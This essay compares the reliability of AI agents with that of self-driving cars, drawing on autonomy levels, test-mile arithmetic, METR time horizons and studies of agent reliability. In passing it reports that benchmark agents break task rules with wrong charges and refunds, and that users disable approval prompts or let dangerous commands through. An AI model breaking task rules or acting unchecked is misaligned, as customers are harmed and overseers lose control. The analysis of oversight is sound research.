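Companies often seem to keep agents within tight limits or use them for work where mistakes are easy to correct, such as programming, which made up much of Anthropic's sample of tool calls. But the sample covers only Anthropic's customers and consists of calls rather than companies, so it does not show how many agents work within tight limits.

The number of narrow agents depends on which systems count as agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. They quote Anthropic's definition, which requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools, and OpenAI's, which requires the system to accomplish tasks independently. Once the shop fixes the workflow, its refund agent no longer fits Anthropic's definition, though it might still fit OpenAI's. A survey based on Anthropic's definition would leave out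 some of the most tightly limited systems.

### Is a new field like a new city?

When Patel compared moving an agent into a new field with moving a working self-driving car to a new city, Karpathy doubted that general models remove that much of the work. Both have a point in the case of the refund agent. If it moves from a shoe shop to a toy shop, it needs new product information and perhaps a different refund cap, but its tools and the kinds of mistake it makes hardly change, much as when a car moves to a new city.

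Insurance claims would be a bigger change. The model could still read the customer's letter, but the rules, the tools and the people who check its work would all be different. A wrongly rejected claim could leave someone unable to repair a house, and a $50 cap would make the agent useless.

California's test requirements distinguish between changes of these kinds. A company must drive 25,000 test miles to extend a light vehicle's domain. To deploy heavy trucks, it must drive 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, though it may drive most of them in other states. Trucks share many roads and traffic laws with cars, but they are harder to stop and can do more damage. Moving a software agent from refunds to insurance claims seems more like moving from cars to trucks than moving between cities.

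In the same interview with Patel, Karpathy said that agents are not very good at work that goes beyond what the internet contains, and that they cannot be relied on to remember what people tell them. Both weaknesses matter when agents enter a new field such as claims handling, where much of what a clerk knows comes from colleagues and past cases. A company can write some of this down for the agent, but it will probably leave out the exceptions that experienced staff take for granted. Karpathy made these remarks in October 2025 and has since become more positive about coding agents.

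Even so, Patel may be right that the move need not take ten years. A claims agent can process thousands of old claims in a day without paying any of them out, while a truck has to drive its test miles. Testing on old claims would uncover many of the agent's mistakes before they affected any customer, though it would not show how customers behave once they know they are dealing with an agent.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

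SAE's levels of driving automation specify who drives and who must be ready to take over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for agents based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without involving its user, so autonomy is a design choice and not only a result of the model's capability. The table applies these levels to the refund agent.

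| Level | User's role | What a clerk does with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Handles the complaint and asks the agent to find the relevant policy |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent and can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions and sends it comments while it handles the case |
| 4 | Approver | Approves refunds that the agent has prepared |
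| 5 | Observer | Watches as the agent completes the case |

Feng and colleagues show that developers can build the lower levels with the same model and tools as the higher ones, so a capable model can run in a product that leaves much of the control with the user. Asked to study the economic effects of generative AI, a level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3, the agent plans and carries out the work, and the user may be able to change it only by sending comments. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, at level 2.

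They also separate autonomy from "agency", by which they mean an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions. An agent that can only use a calculator can do very little, even if it runs all day without supervision. The autonomy level alone therefore does not show how much damage an agent could do. A level 5 refund agent with a $50 cap may be safer than a level 4 agent that can pay any amount, especially if the clerk approves payments out of habit.

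Driving levels have a similar gap. A company's service would be Level 4 whether it covered a few streets or most of California. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* deals with this by defining each automated feature by its level and its domain.

Levels also describe the user's role but not how well the user performs it. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, most testers had the role of approver but let a dangerous command through. The approver may not be a person, because Feng and colleagues count another AI system as a possible user. Levels also don't show whether an error can be undone.

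Users may not know their role. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Lassiter and Bent's own definition of autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, adds to the confusion. An agent that could work alone but must ask before every action is highly autonomous by this definition, but not by Feng and colleagues'.

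Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue autonomy certificates describing how an agent behaves, for other developers and agents to use. A customer of the online shop would learn very little from a certificate that gave only an autonomy level. The certificate would also need to list the tools the agent can use, whom it can pay, how much it can spend and who checks its work, much as a company applying to run driverless cars in California must list the roads and hours in which they will operate.

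## How fast reliability has grown in cars and in agents

People who compare agents with self-driving cars are mostly forecasting that a dependable product will arrive a decade or more after a convincing demonstration. Karpathy expected agents that could do the work of an employee or an intern to take a decade. When Patel asked him why not one year or fifty, he listed abilities that agents lacked, such as remembering what people tell them and operating a computer well. He added that he had watched predictions in AI succeed and fail for about 15 years, and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

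This feeling is hard to check, but self-driving cars have a public record, and researchers have now measured agents for long enough to compare the two.

### Forty years of self-driving

The length of the delay in driving depends on which demonstration starts the clock and what counts as a product.

| Date | Event | Years since Karpathy's ride |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Carnegie Mellon's truck drives itself on roads | −28 |
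| About 2014 | Karpathy has a faultless ride in Palo Alto | 0 |
| 2018 | California lets Waymo test without a safety driver | 4 |
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public around Phoenix | 6 |
| May 2024 | Waymo gives 50,000 paid rides a week | 10 |
| March 2026 | Waymo gives 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 cities | 12 |
| September 2026 | Waymo's service reaches 14 cities | 12 |

The two ride totals are the company's own figures, as reported in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, and the 14 cities come from Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Paying passengers could travel without a driver about six years after Karpathy's ride, but it took ten years for the service to become large enough for many people to notice. It then grew tenfold in 22 months.

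Waymo's service is still small. Uber provides more than a million rides an hour worldwide, so Waymo's 500,000 rides a week equal about half an hour of Uber's business. Waymo's cars are also unevenly distributed. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 2,600 cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix combined, but only 50 to 100 or so in each of Dallas, Houston and Orlando. The company is now expanding quickly, though. It enlarged its service area in five cities in one week of October 2026, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

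Karpathy considers self-driving unfinished until it works at such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. Recent figures from California support him on the economics. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% more than at its previous peak in April. From July to September, 47.9% of its miles carried no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Some of that may be temporary, because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and was preparing to serve new areas.

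A decade is also how long the work took at the company that got furthest. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2021, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Someone who had ridden in a good demonstration by either company and predicted a product within ten years would have been too optimistic.

### Proof by miles and proof by runs

Cars would have needed years to prove themselves even if the software had been ready early. In 2016 the research organisation RAND worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. If deaths occur at random at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e⁻ʳⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, so:

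failure-free distance needed = 3 / failure rate

American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, so they passed RAND's distance about a week later. But that distance assumes no deaths, and the motorcyclist's death in Phoenix has to count because the national rate includes deaths regardless of who was to blame. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the death adds about 40 weeks of driving before Waymo can make the claim.

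The same formula applies to agents, with tasks in place of miles. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without an error, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. If each task takes ten minutes and 100 copies work at the same time, the test takes five hours. This speed is probably the largest advantage agents have over cars in gaining reliability, because developers can find out overnight whether a change worked.

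The test results apply only to the kind of inputs tested. Three thousand invoices from March will contain few of the credit notes that suppliers send at the end of the year. The results also apply only to the model tested. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and a company that switched had evidence about an agent it no longer used. Cars have this problem too, since Waymo changed its software many times over those 271 million miles. Waymo can't drive that distance again for each version, but the agent's owner can repeat a five-hour test.

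A person or a program also has to check each run for errors. If a program does the checking and catches only half of the errors, 3,000 apparently clean runs show only that the failure rate is below 2 in 1,000, rather than below 1 in 1,000. If a person does it at six minutes per run, checking the five-hour test takes 300 hours. So agents lose much of their advantage over cars where only an expert can judge the result, but keep it where a program can, as with code that has good tests.

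### Running the same task five times

Most published scores for agents come from a single attempt at each task, which doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran every task in two benchmarks five times on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that ask a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including changing bookings and paying refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because others had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

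They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. From the results, they calculated 12 measures in four groups.

| Group | What it measures | What happened over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost | Low for all models, with little improvement |
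| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults, new formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with faults and formats, but rewording still upsets many |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Stated confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks the rules of the task | The newest models break fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common breach |

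The overall score, an average of the first three groups, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, though the models became much more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average so that good scores in the other groups could not offset a rare disaster.

The flat trend is hard to interpret because their "reliability" is not a count of nines. They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails every run gets a perfect 1, while a far more useful one that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36. The trend may therefore look flat partly because models have begun to solve hard tasks some of the time.

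At high success rates the score does rise with the success rate, from 0.64 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time to 0.96 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. Every model scored low, so each had many tasks on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and none can have been close to 99% reliable across all tasks. Five runs per task are too few to say more about higher success rates, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing all five and looking perfect.

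Predictability matters most for handing tasks to a human, because an agent that cannot tell which of its answers are wrong will ask for help with correct ones and submit wrong ones. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse at telling the two apart than older models.

The researchers acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of real work, that they tried only one software set-up for each, and that a language model judged whether rules were broken. Readers found a mistake in how an early version of the paper calculated consistency. The researchers corrected it, and the gains were still small in the version they presented at a conference in 2026. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been replaced, so the study would have to be repeated to find out whether their successors are steadier.

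### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, which gives models software tasks, measures each task's length by how long skilled people took to do it, and fits a curve of success against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR (2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

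Succeeding half the time is a poor standard for an agent that works alone, so METR also reads the curve at 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copies the figures for several models from METR's data file, along with the ranges that METR considers 95% likely to contain the true values.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
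| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortens the tasks agents can complete by a factor of 5 to 10. Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. But the ranges overlap so much that the difference in growth may be noise. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was. METR's David Rein has stressed that the estimates are very uncertain, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

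Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 45 seconds and Opus 4.6 one of about 20 seconds, although Opus 4.6 has the longer horizon at both levels METR publishes. These estimates are probably meaningless, because the curve was not made to be read so far from the data.

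METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks, though difficulty did rise with length above and below that range. A company that splits a half-hour job into five-minute pieces to make its agent more reliable may therefore gain very little reliability on each piece, while any of the six pieces can fail.

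METR's tasks are also more forgiving than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes that a program can score every task, the agent deals with nobody else, and few tasks penalize small mistakes. Driving is nearly the opposite in that last respect.

Figures from inside the AI companies are much lower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work with agents. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons projected from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three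 to four times.

Naam increased OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and broken tools, so the 16 minutes is partly his estimate. He also reports that the figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The staff's choice of work could explain some of this, because people who trust an agent more will give it vaguer and harder jobs. Its success rate can then stay flat even as the agent improves, just as human takeovers become more frequent when a robotaxi company moves its tests from the suburbs into the city.

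Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, report that measuring this progress is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve on work that a program can check, but did worse on work that needed judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

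These are the same kinds of work in which clean runs are hard to recognise. When a program can mark each attempt, a developer can train a model on thousands of attempts and use thousands more to show that it improved. Both steps are harder for a task such as writing to an angry customer, because a program can't easily mark the letter.

### Whether each nine costs the same

If Karpathy's rule about nines is right, each period of equal effort should cut failures by the same factor. His estimate for Tesla implies one nine, or a tenfold cut in failures, every 20 to 30 months.

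Agents can be roughly compared with cars using METR's model, in which each doubling of the time horizon cuts the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by a constant factor. That factor can be calculated from the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Adding a nine of reliability takes about 4.3 doublings with the gap measured for Opus 4.5, and about 5.6 with the gap for Opus 4.6. At 131 days per doubling, that is one nine every 18 to 24 months, close to Karpathy's pace for cars.

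By this estimate, Opus 4.5 succeeds on about 77% of hour-long tasks, and its successors would reach 99% about two and a quarter years later, in early 2028, and 99.9% in 2029 or 2030. That is sooner than Karpathy's decade, but the estimate applies only to software tasks like METR's.

The agreement between the two rates is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's curve assumes that the nines are equally spaced, and Fithian's analysis suggests that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. Progress may also have sped up since. From METR's chart, Naam reads an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some models entirely, so the record may also have gaps.

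If a laboratory doubles its spending each year and gains a nine every two years, each nine costs about four times as much as the last. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, each nine could be getting more expensive even while the pace of improvement holds steady or rises.

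The California figures that Hubbard analyses show that how fast self-driving cars have become more reliable depends heavily on which failure one counts. From one quarter to the next, Waymo's collisions fell by about 40%, from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. The state counts any contact as a collision, however slight. Over the same six months, the rate at which the cars stopped for help from remote staff stayed at 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles.

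A self-driving car's collision rate cannot keep falling tenfold indefinitely, because other drivers cause some collisions. Even a perfect car would sometimes be hit while waiting at a red light. Agents also have a minimum failure rate, because some requests contradict themselves and some tasks depend on broken tools, which is why Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure. Near that minimum, each additional nine of reliability would look impossibly hard to reach, even if the system itself were still improving at the same rate.

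To test the rule properly, a developer would have to run successive versions of its agent thousands of times on the same private set of realistic tasks, then publish the failure rates along with the staff time and computing used between versions. A robotaxi company could do the same with injury crashes on a fixed set of streets. No company has published both the failure rates and the work between versions in this way, so it remains unknown in both fields whether each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work.

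Each additional nine takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate, even if it takes no more effort to build. By the formula above, a developer needs about 300 clean runs to show two nines, 3,000 to show three and 30,000 to show four. If a person spends six minutes checking each run, the checking takes 30, 300 and 3,000 hours.

### Products that need someone watching

Tesla and Waymo have both worked on self-driving cars for a decade or more, and Tesla's supervised system has reached about 250 times as many vehicles as Waymo's driverless one.

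Coding agents have followed the faster path. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. It also reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These figures come from its own study of about 235,000 users, and they measure how much people use agents, not how often the agents are right. Rabanser and colleagues give the likely reason that use and reliability can differ so much: a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect, so an agent that fails on one task in ten can still save time. Without that review, every failure would reach a customer.

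If Karpathy's estimate of a decade refers to supervised agents, it has already proved wrong for programming. There is far less evidence either way for unsupervised agents. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, at most 73% had a person involved, so at least a quarter had none, but many of these may only have looked something up.

The line between the two forms is also less clear for agents than for cars. Since August 2026, Claude Code on most individual and team plans has by default used an automatic check to block risky actions, instead of asking a person to approve each step. Nuro, which tests driverless cars, lets such agents run experiments overnight and has its engineers review the finished code in the morning. By then, an agent may have taken several hundred actions.

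In California, a company needs a permit before it can take the safety driver out of a car, but no one issues such permits for software agents. Anthropic found that by June 2026, users were starting a quarter of their Claude Code sessions with all approval prompts turned off. Unsupervised agents can therefore spread as fast as people lose patience with supervising them, whether or not anyone has measured a tenfold drop in their failure rate.
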